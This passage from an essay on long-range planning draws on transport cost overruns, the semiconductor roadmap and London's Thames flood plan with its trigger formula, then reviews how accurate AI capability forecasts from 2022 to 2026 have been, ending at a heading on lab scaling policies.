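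A good record can also be misleading about rare disasters. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the risk of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. Ten years without an attack are weak evidence about which estimate was closer to the true risk.

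### Large projects

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, compared actual with forecast construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten cost more than forecast, even though the people who plan a project can usually influence how it turns out. The average overrun was 28 percent across all projects, 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads.

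For 101 of these projects, they could compare the overrun with T, the number of years from the decision to build until opening. The fitted overrun is 0.4 + 4.64T percent, which is about 14 percent for a three-year project and 47 percent for a ten-year one. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) fits the same kind of line to 78 Dutch projects and gets −11.15 + 3.74T percent, which is about zero at three years and 26 percent at ten.

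T in these lines is the time a project actually took, including delays, and nobody knows that figure at the start. The lines therefore don't establish that planning further ahead leads to larger overruns. If a tunnel floods during construction, it will open late and cost more, so floods alone could make the line slope upwards even if projects with longer schedules were no riskier. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that each year of delay adds about $46 million to the cost of a billion-dollar project, but the correlation can't establish that the delay causes the extra cost. Duration also explains only 12 percent of the variation in overruns in their data and 8 percent in the Dutch data, so most of the difference between projects comes from other factors.

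Measured overruns also depend on which projects the researchers could get data for. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reviews earlier studies, including one that found an average overrun of only 7.9 percent, with larger percentage overruns on smaller projects.

Flyvbjerg has since built a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Just under half came in on budget, but only 8.5 percent were both on budget and on time, his co-author says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), so more than four in five of the on-budget projects must have finished late. In a newer count of over 22,000 projects, about 0.5 percent met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits, according to Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects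 Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

These counts don't distinguish between a project that opens a day late and one that opens ten years late, and they aren't sorted by planned length. They are good evidence that late delivery is normal, but a manager can't use them to work out how much more time to allow for a five-year project than for a two-year one.

### Accurate plans and useful plans

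An organization can improve its record by promising less. If the bottle firm expects to build its factory in three years but promises it in five, it will probably keep its promise, but that won't show its customers how well it forecasts. A fairer test would compare its promise with a baseline, such as the average time that similar factories took.

A plan can also be wrong and still useful. Suppose the firm plans to launch a new bottle in March, but a mold arrives late and the launch slips to May. If every department worked to the same date and moved it together, the advertisements and the bottles will still appear together. If each department had used its own guess, the guesses might have been closer to May on average, but the advertisements could have run a month before there was anything to sell. Kott and Perconti mention a similar view among forecasting researchers, that the agreement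 people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast's accuracy.

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people acted on them. Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting consultancy, argues that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions, and that the best forecasts often don't come true because someone prevented the outcome. Suppose a lab predicts that its next model will help criminals break into computers, adds a safeguard before release, and sees no such crimes. Judged only by the number of crimes, the prediction would look like a false alarm. To score it fairly, the lab would have to write down what it expected the model to do without the safeguard, then test the model with the safeguard switched off.

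## Case histories: the semiconductor roadmap and London's flood plan

Organizations sometimes plan decades ahead without trusting their forecasts that far. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) covered about the next fifteen years, and the chip industry kept revising it until 2016. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, meant to protect London from the sea, runs to the end of the century, but most of its spending comes after 2050.

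### How rival chipmakers shared a roadmap

To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs new machines for printing circuits, new chemicals, new measuring tools and new design software, all in the same year. A supplier that makes only one of these can't tell on its own which year that will be. In the early 1990s American chipmakers began writing a shared roadmap so that research in all these areas would keep pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined them for an update in 1998, and the five regions produced a full edition in 1999, according to the 2001 summary of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Later full editions came out every two years, with updates in between.

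The roadmap listed what chips would require in each future year. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives some of the 1999 targets. The half-pitch of memory chips, roughly half the distance from one wire to the next, was to shrink from 180 nanometers in 1999 to 100 in 2005 and 35 in 2014. Over the same period, the error in lining up a chip's layers had to fall from 65 nanometers to 15. A company that made alignment equipment could therefore see what its customers would need, and when. A notice in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009) says the document ignores commercial considerations about individual products, so rivals could agree on a requirement without revealing how they meant to meet it.

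Nobody knew how to meet many of the requirements. According to Semiconductor Digest, the tables marked these in red, for "no known solutions". Yellow meant that researchers were pursuing solutions, and white that solutions existed. Kahng calls the red entries "red bricks" and also defines them as requirements that need billions of dollars in research and development. In the 2001 edition, the red areas mostly began within five years. The industry planned fifteen years ahead while admitting that it could not yet make the chips for most of those years. The colors showed researchers where work was needed, and showed everyone else that a figure for 2014 was a requirement the industry might not meet.

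### Which targets came true

Memory makers beat the 1999 schedule. It called for a half-pitch of 35 nanometers in 2014, and Samsung began mass-producing 20-nanometer memory chips that year.

The roadmap overestimated processor speed. Kahng's slides on the 2001 edition show speed doubling about every three years until 2010 and then about every five years until 2016, which multiplies it by 2³ × 2^1.2, or about 18. The fastest desktop processors of 2001 ran at about 2 gigahertz, so the forecast implied about 37 gigahertz in 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz. Faster chips would have overheated, so manufacturers had switched to putting several processors on each chip.

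The roadmap may have partly caused the success with memory. If every supplier prepares for the same date, the date becomes easier to meet, and a chipmaker that knows its rivals' schedule has a reason to beat it. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* gives an example from the early American workshops. Participants saw that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flatter insulation between the layers. This led SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, to concentrate on chemical-mechanical planarization, a polishing technique.

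The planning did steer research, but nobody knows how much later the technique would have arrived without it. Gordon Moore made his observation in 1965, and the industry kept up the pace for over 25 years before it had a national roadmap. The roadmap may have helped sustain the trend, but it can't have started it, and it couldn't stop processors from overheating.

The 2015 edition was the last, most likely because there were fewer companies left to coordinate. Each generation of factories cost more than the one before, and by 2016 only a handful of firms could afford the most advanced ones. Those firms could deal with their suppliers directly and had good reasons to keep their plans secret. Making transistors smaller also mattered less to products such as sensors and phones, and the final edition covered it in one chapter among several, ITRS's *More Moore* (2015). A successor, the International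 Roadmap for Devices and Systems, covers a wider range of technology.

### London's plan for a rising sea

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that rise across the river when a storm pushes the sea towards London. Its designers used climate assumptions from the early 1970s and expected it to serve until 2030. A major change to the defenses takes 20 to 30 years, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024), so the Environment Agency, which manages England's flood defenses, began planning the next stage in 2002.

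The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) proposed to protect London through a series of smaller works. It rejected a single large investment at the start, enough for the whole century, as expensive and environmentally damaging, and warned that this could become a "white elephant" if the risk grew more slowly than predicted. The works would cost £1.5 billion in the first 25 years and £1.8 billion in the next 15. The remaining £6–7 billion would be spent after 2050, and the amount would depend on a choice that the agency left open. The two leading options were to adapt the existing barrier or to build a new one further downstream, and both required the same works until 2070.

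London's flood plan is a practical example of the test from operations theory, under which information about the future is irrelevant if it wouldn't change the first step. In *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, Reeder and Ranger describe how the planners first prepared for extreme water levels to rise by as much as 4.2 meters by 2100. Later modeling cut that upper bound to 2.7 meters and put the most likely rise at 0.9 meters. The revision did not change the near-term recommendations.

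Leaving the choice open still costs money. The agency recommends foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later, and these cost more than ordinary ones. It also wants councils to reserve land for defenses that London may never build.

### How to set a trigger

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defenses, the number of people at risk and how often the barrier closes. It checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten, or sooner if an indicator changes quickly.

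The Thames Barrier is limited to an average of 50 closures a year. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that more closures would make the barrier more expensive to maintain, leave less time for repairs and obstruct shipping. If the agency raises the river walls upstream, it can let higher tides through and close the gates less often.

Like the bottle firm with its factory, the agency has to decide at least one lead time before it needs the higher walls. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows one decision point based on the best estimate and an earlier one that allows for uncertainty. For a quantity that rises steadily, we can write the cautious version as

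trigger = limit − fastest plausible rate × (lead time + review interval)

Suppose a wall will be too low once the sea has risen by 30 cm. Raising the wall takes 15 years, and the agency checks the sea level every five, so up to 20 years could pass between the sea reaching the level that triggers a decision and the work being finished. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea would rise by 7.2 cm in that time, so the trigger should be 22.8 cm. If the sea could rise by 10 mm a year, the trigger should be 10 cm. If the agency uses the lower trigger and the sea keeps rising at 3.6 mm a year, the agency will decide about 36 years too early. It can limit the waste by starting with surveys and designs, which are cheap, and postponing construction.

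If the sea could rise by 20 mm a year, the formula gives a trigger of −10 cm. The sea could then rise the full 30 cm before the wall was ready, so the agency should start work immediately. A trigger is useful only when the quantity it tracks changes slowly relative to the lead time, which is a serious problem for the triggers in AI labs' scaling policies.

The indicator also has to measure the right thing. According to Carbon Brief (2014), the agency closed the barrier 43 times in the winter of 2013–14, up to February 18, but 38 closures were because of river flooding and only five because of the tide. Using an average keeps one wet winter from setting off decades of construction, but a real change then takes longer to show.

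### What the reviews changed

The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. A planner who used only the average since 1911 would have underestimated the current rate by more than half. The Environment Agency kept the planned heights of the defenses but reconsidered the deadlines for reaching them. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new dates.

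| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new arrangement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The last two rows show that the time allowed between choosing and finishing grew from 20 years to 30. The agency added the time to leave enough room for planning and approval, so sea level rise was not the only reason the deadlines changed. It also increased the planning time for the downstream defenses from five years to between 10 and 15. Every trigger depends on a forecast of how long a project will take, and the record of large projects suggests that they usually take longer than forecast.

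The review also found that all the options, including some that had not been favorites in 2012, were now much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept every option open. If it had chosen in 2012, it would have relied on a ranking that did not last.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a general method for plans of this kind. The planner lists the possible actions and works out when each would stop meeting the plan's objectives, which is the action's "adaptation tipping point". The date depends on the scenario and only has to be roughly right, such as "within 50 years, at earliest 40 and at latest 60". The planner then draws something like a metro map, on which each line is an action and each station is a chance to change to another.

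In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each work for the next century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years, after which the planner would have to switch. Action C would work for the century in every scenario but one. A planner who prefers C because it costs less can start with it, as long as someone watches for that scenario and A, B or D is still available if it occurs.

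The method therefore also needs signposts, which are the things to monitor, and a trigger for each one. The wall in the earlier example becomes too low at the tipping point of 30 cm. The cautious trigger is 10 cm, so that building starts before then.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of a real decision about water in the Rhine Delta. This showed that planners can use the method, but didn't show that it works better than the alternatives. They cite a 1993 warning that watching one plan unfold can't prove a planning method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. London has only one estuary plan, so it doesn't allow that comparison. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) cite a finding that very little work had evaluated how useful adaptation pathways are to their users. Much of the published account comes from participants, including Reeder, who worked at the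 Environment Agency.

London has avoided tidal flooding since 2012, but this is weak evidence that the plan works. The Thames Barrier already protected central London against a surge with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year, so a decade without a larger surge was 99 percent likely with or without the plan. The chip roadmap is also hard to evaluate, because no one can observe how the industry would have developed without it. Survivorship bias is likely too, since both plans are well known partly because they lasted.

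### Dates for partners, triggers for the sea

| | Semiconductor roadmap | Thames Estuary 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to coordinate | Rival chipmakers and their suppliers in five regions | One agency, with councils, landowners and other public bodies |
| Pace of the measured quantity | Planned half-pitch fell about 10% a year | Sea level rises about 3.6 mm a year |
| Full revision | Every 2 years | Every 10 years, with checks every 5 |
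| Warning before harm | Unsolved problems, visible years before production | Rising sea level and closures, visible decades ahead |

The chip industry needed dates because its members had to be ready at the same time. A supplier would have had no customers if it finished three years early, and would have delayed everyone else if it finished three years late. London has to prepare for a rise in sea level that doesn't follow a fixed schedule, so it makes sense to fix the height of a wall and let the date change. The agency still needs dates for its partners, since a council can't redesign a riverbank on the day an indicator reaches its trigger.

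The two plans also had different kinds of warning. Engineers could see a red brick years before a missed target reduced sales. London's flood agency can track indicators such as the average sea level for decades and see when the risk is growing. But a storm could overtop a wall in any year, and the agency can't use the indicators to predict which one.

### A trigger plan under strain

Few plans based on adaptive pathways have had time to fail outright, though London's may come closest. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that senior officials at the agency had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than the agency had expected. RIA Novosti's summary of the same report, *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), adds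 that heavy use had worn the barrier faster and hindered repairs, and that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

If closures reach 50 a year by 2035, they will hit the limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency could reduce closures sooner by managing river floods in other ways, which the 2012 plan already called for within 25 years. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a news article, the sea-level researcher Ivan Haigh is fairly confident that this, together with better forecasts and higher walls, could keep the barrier in service until 2050 or 2060, which is still short of 2070. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticizes the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that London got its barrier 31 years after the flood of 1953.

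The plan has not failed in the sense that matters most, since the defenses have held and the indicators gave warning. But the warning helps only if the government chooses a replacement in time. The table shows the latest year in which it could do so.

| Replacement needed by | If it takes 20 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |

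The current 2040 deadline for the decision is early enough if the barrier lasts until 2070, or if it lasts until 2060 and the work takes only 20 years. If London needs a replacement by 2050 and the work takes 30 years, the decision was due in 2020, three years before the agency finished its first full review.

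## The record of AI capability forecasts

London's flood planners may miss a deadline even though the sea level they track rises only a few millimeters a year. AI capabilities have changed much faster, doubling every few months by some measures. Careful forecasts of those capabilities go back only a few years, and much of the record concerns a few benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

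### Which way forecasters erred

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how well the best models would do by June 2025 on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The experts underestimated progress, giving the actual results probabilities of only 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, respectively. Superforecasters, who had done well on political questions, underestimated it even more. The three misses are probably only slightly stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one would be, because much the same advances raised all three scores.

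Forecasters can also start from an outdated view of what AI can already do, and this error matters more to anyone planning safeguards. In a study that the institute published in July 2025, most of the biosecurity experts did not expect AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, almost eight months before the end of the forecast period, METR published a result of 3 hours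 and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, exceeding the public's forecast and nearly reaching the other two.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate of the trend. Newer models had been doubling the figure roughly every four months, and that faster trend would have given 6.4 hours. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so this one must have existed inside a lab while panelists were still answering, and part of the progress they failed to foresee had already happened.

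*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes numbers that readers can check along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, compared the predicted pace of progress with the actual pace. A measure that took a year to make six months of predicted progress would score 50 percent. In February, the overall score was about 65 percent, and by July more data had raised it to about 75 percent. The result depends partly on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, gave a February mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

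The project's expected dates also kept moving. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that a lab would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August the three forecasters found little change and felt somewhat more confident.

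In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that could replace a lab's human researchers to arrive during 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also estimated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as it does five months later in the scenario. This doesn't contradict the earlier grade, which covered different measures in a different year. But a lab that rewrote its plans to match each update would have moved an important date by more than a year twice in 2026.

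The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following year and grades them in its next edition. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48 percent) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Giving half credit for the partial ones raises the success rate to 57 percent. The score doesn't measure whether progress was faster or slower than expected, and many of the predictions were about companies and governments. Without a baseline, the score is also limited evidence of forecasting skill.

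| Forecast | Made | Resolved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | June 2025 | Too slow |
| Biosecurity threshold, Forecasting Research Institute | Published July 2025 | Early 2025 | About five years too late |
| *AI 2027*, numbers for 2025 | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Too fast |
| Task length, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | End of 2026, but nearly reached on May 8 | Too slow |
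| State of AI Report | Yearly, 2018–2025 | A year later | 48 percent correct, no clear direction |

Most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but a planner can't correct for that by shortening every forecast's timeline. Doing so would have made *AI 2027* less accurate, because it already predicted progress that was too fast. The direction of the error probably depends on who is forecasting. People who write a scenario about very fast progress tend to expect it, while a broad panel may rely on a longer history of slower progress.

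### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

Some measures of AI progress are easier to extrapolate than others. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. It then tests a model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's "time horizon", a term unrelated to planning horizons.

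The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and an exponential curve fits the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. Each model's score is far less certain than the trend. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If task length doubles every four months, the top of that interval is about eight months of progress above the estimate, and the bottom is almost six months below it. These errors only partly cancel out across models, because every model is tested on much the same tasks.

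METR's tasks are also becoming too easy, and its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Even a correct forecast of task length for late 2027 might therefore be impossible to confirm.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, rose abruptly in 2026. When the test launched in March, the best models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecaster would have needed to predict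 both the model's ability and the setup, which changed the score by about 30 points.

Steady improvement can produce a jump like this. Suppose a test consists of puzzles that each take 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will solve 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, of the puzzles. At 90 percent per step it solves 12 percent, and at 98 percent it solves 67 percent. A forecaster can learn little from scores near the bottom of the scale, since models with 60 and 80 percent reliability per step both score about 1 percent or less. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't work exactly like this, but many tests partly do, as do many dangerous tasks. For example, a model that usually fails by the sixth step gives little help to an attacker who needs 20 steps to work.

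### Doubling every seven months or every four

A smooth trend is a good guide only if the forecaster knows its slope. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled every seven months. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling about every three and a half months, or growth of about 10 times a year instead of 3.3 times.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists METR's estimates as of February 2026 as 183 days for all models and 123 days for models since 2023. The estimate for models since 2023 had been 165 days before METR added new models and changed its method. Akimov's own estimate for the last six months was 46 days. As with technology costs, using a longer history reduces the noise but includes more of the old trend.

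The table shows how much a quantity would grow if it doubled every seven months or every four.

| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8× | 2.8× | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3× | 8× | 2.4 |
| 24 | 10.8× | 64× | 5.9 |
| 36 | 35× | 512× | 14 |

After t months the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2^(t/4 − t/7), a ratio that doubles about every nine months. At six months the difference is smaller than the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's current score. After two years it is about sixfold, so the forecasts imply models with very different capabilities.

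Forecasts based on the recent trend still vary widely. METR estimates a doubling time of 123 days, with a confidence interval of 100 to 149 days. Over two years, that interval implies growth of about 30 to 158 times, assuming the trend doesn't change.

The choice of trend affects forecasts of when models will reach a given capability level less than forecasts of their level on a given date. If models can do five-hour tasks today, 40-hour tasks, equivalent to a working week, are three doublings away. That takes 12 months on the fast trend and 21 months on the slow one. The nine-month gap is awkward for a lab deciding when to have something ready, but it seems much easier to plan around than a sixfold difference in capability level.

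The lab also has to decide which task length corresponds to the ability it cares about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the need to make this choice a huge weakness of their original method, because it is unclear what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the required length, measured at 80 percent success, from three years to one. If task length doubles every four months, that change brings the forecast date forward by about six months, with no change in the measured trend.

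### Why a forecast of loss need not predict a skill

Pretraining loss is another smooth measure available to labs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The post also made OpenAI's own record public.

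Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that loss on OpenAI's chart hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone who correctly predicted in 2023 that loss would stay nearly flat, and assumed that ability would too, would have missed the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

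In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used each model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about half as fast as overall progress, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. The share may differ at the leading labs, whose models are not in the sample.

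Loss is also an average over all the text in a sample, so a large change in something rare may barely affect it. Suppose a skill matters for one word in every 10,000, and a new model gives the right word there a probability of 90 percent, up from 1 percent in the old model. Its loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year, so this improvement would equal about a week of ordinary progress, too little to notice on the chart.

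A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Forecasters can match capabilities to loss levels after the fact, but a lab needs to do so in advance to plan its roadmap.

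Other broad measures have a milder version of this problem. According to METR, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Readers can't tell from its score of 2 hours and 17 minutes which tasks are in which third. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that one of its four measures of progress showed no acceleration when reasoning models appeared. This measure comes from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on a particular skill can therefore lag behind a general speed-up, at least for a while.

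### Two changes of trend in 2026

The smooth trends have also changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

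In the main public calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Given this spread, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

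Outsiders cannot check the study properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from accelerating other developers. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the answers right. Good scores on well-specified tasks also may not carry over to messier work.

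People who have studied the public data disagree about the shape of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted other lines to METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched it quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone with data from only the public models could believe there was a jump without acceleration, but that data from the unreleased models rule this out. If that is right, outside forecasters lacked the data they needed to see the new trend.

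They also disagree about the cause. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models did not speed up until a year later, possibly because of the same improvement. This explanation has some appeal, since each company has sped up only once. But anyone who accepts it has to explain why METR, which saw the redacted evidence, came to a different view.

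The second change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In the best fit, the lines meet in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

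By January 2026, the measure had been smooth for more than three years. A forecaster who extended the old line at that point would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by late November, but the new line gives a fall of about 0.12.

Thirteen models are not many for estimating two slopes and the date of a bend, and the second slope is based only on the most recent ones. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, which can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artifact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. One worry is that newer models get more training on code, which would make them look better on a sample of code. Ivanov tested the downloadable models on other kinds of text and got much the same results.

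A less dramatic explanation, proposed by the commenter gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects one company catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out.

The bend in loss does not appear in two indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on December 5 to explain this mismatch. Models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Loss measures the prediction of one piece of text at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of pieces before it answers. This possibility is one more reason not to translate a forecast of loss directly into a forecast of skill.

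The competing explanations for the speed-up lead to different forecasts. Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 before the speed-up. If the speed-up was a temporary burst, next year's gain might be 15 points. If it was a lasting shift, the gain should be about 29. If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, the gain could be 50 or more. The past year's data fit all three explanations quite well.

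### How far ahead the forecasts are useful

For broad measures such as task length, a single-figure forecast is reasonable up to about six months ahead, provided nobody treats it as accurate to better than a factor of two. Over six months, using the wrong one of the two doubling times puts a forecast off by a factor of 1.6. A new model can also cause a jump, as Mythos Preview did when it doubled the record during the panel's survey.

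For forecasts six months to two years ahead, a planner needs a range that covers at least two plausible growth rates. The range should also allow for a change in trend, because the trend changed twice in 2026. Beyond two years, the fast and slow forecasts differ by a factor of six or more, so neither a single estimate nor a range that wide would help much in choosing between plans.

| Distance | Broad measure, such as task length | Particular skill or test score |
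|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | Single figure, good to a factor of about two | Wide range |
| 6 months to 2 years | Range covering several growth rates | Neither |
| More than 2 years | Neither | Neither |

Progress on particular skills is harder to forecast. After ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to 70 percent in eight months, a realistic forecast for a new test a year ahead would have to range from nearly zero to nearly solved. A range that wide is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. These limits on forecasting are judgments based on a handful of cases, and a quieter period could make all of them look too pessimistic.

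Forecasts of major milestones are further apart still. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The same experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that can replace a lab's researchers to arrive in 2027. The second milestone is narrower and could come much sooner, which explains some of the difference, but a lab that relied on either date alone would be taking a large risk.

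The lab can instead plan around the fastest plausible progress, as London's flood planners do when they set a trigger. But estimates of the fastest plausible progress are also forecasts, and people get them wrong too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimates imply that the factor at Anthropic was about 1.7 by October.

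## Scaling policies: how often to test and how much warning to leave

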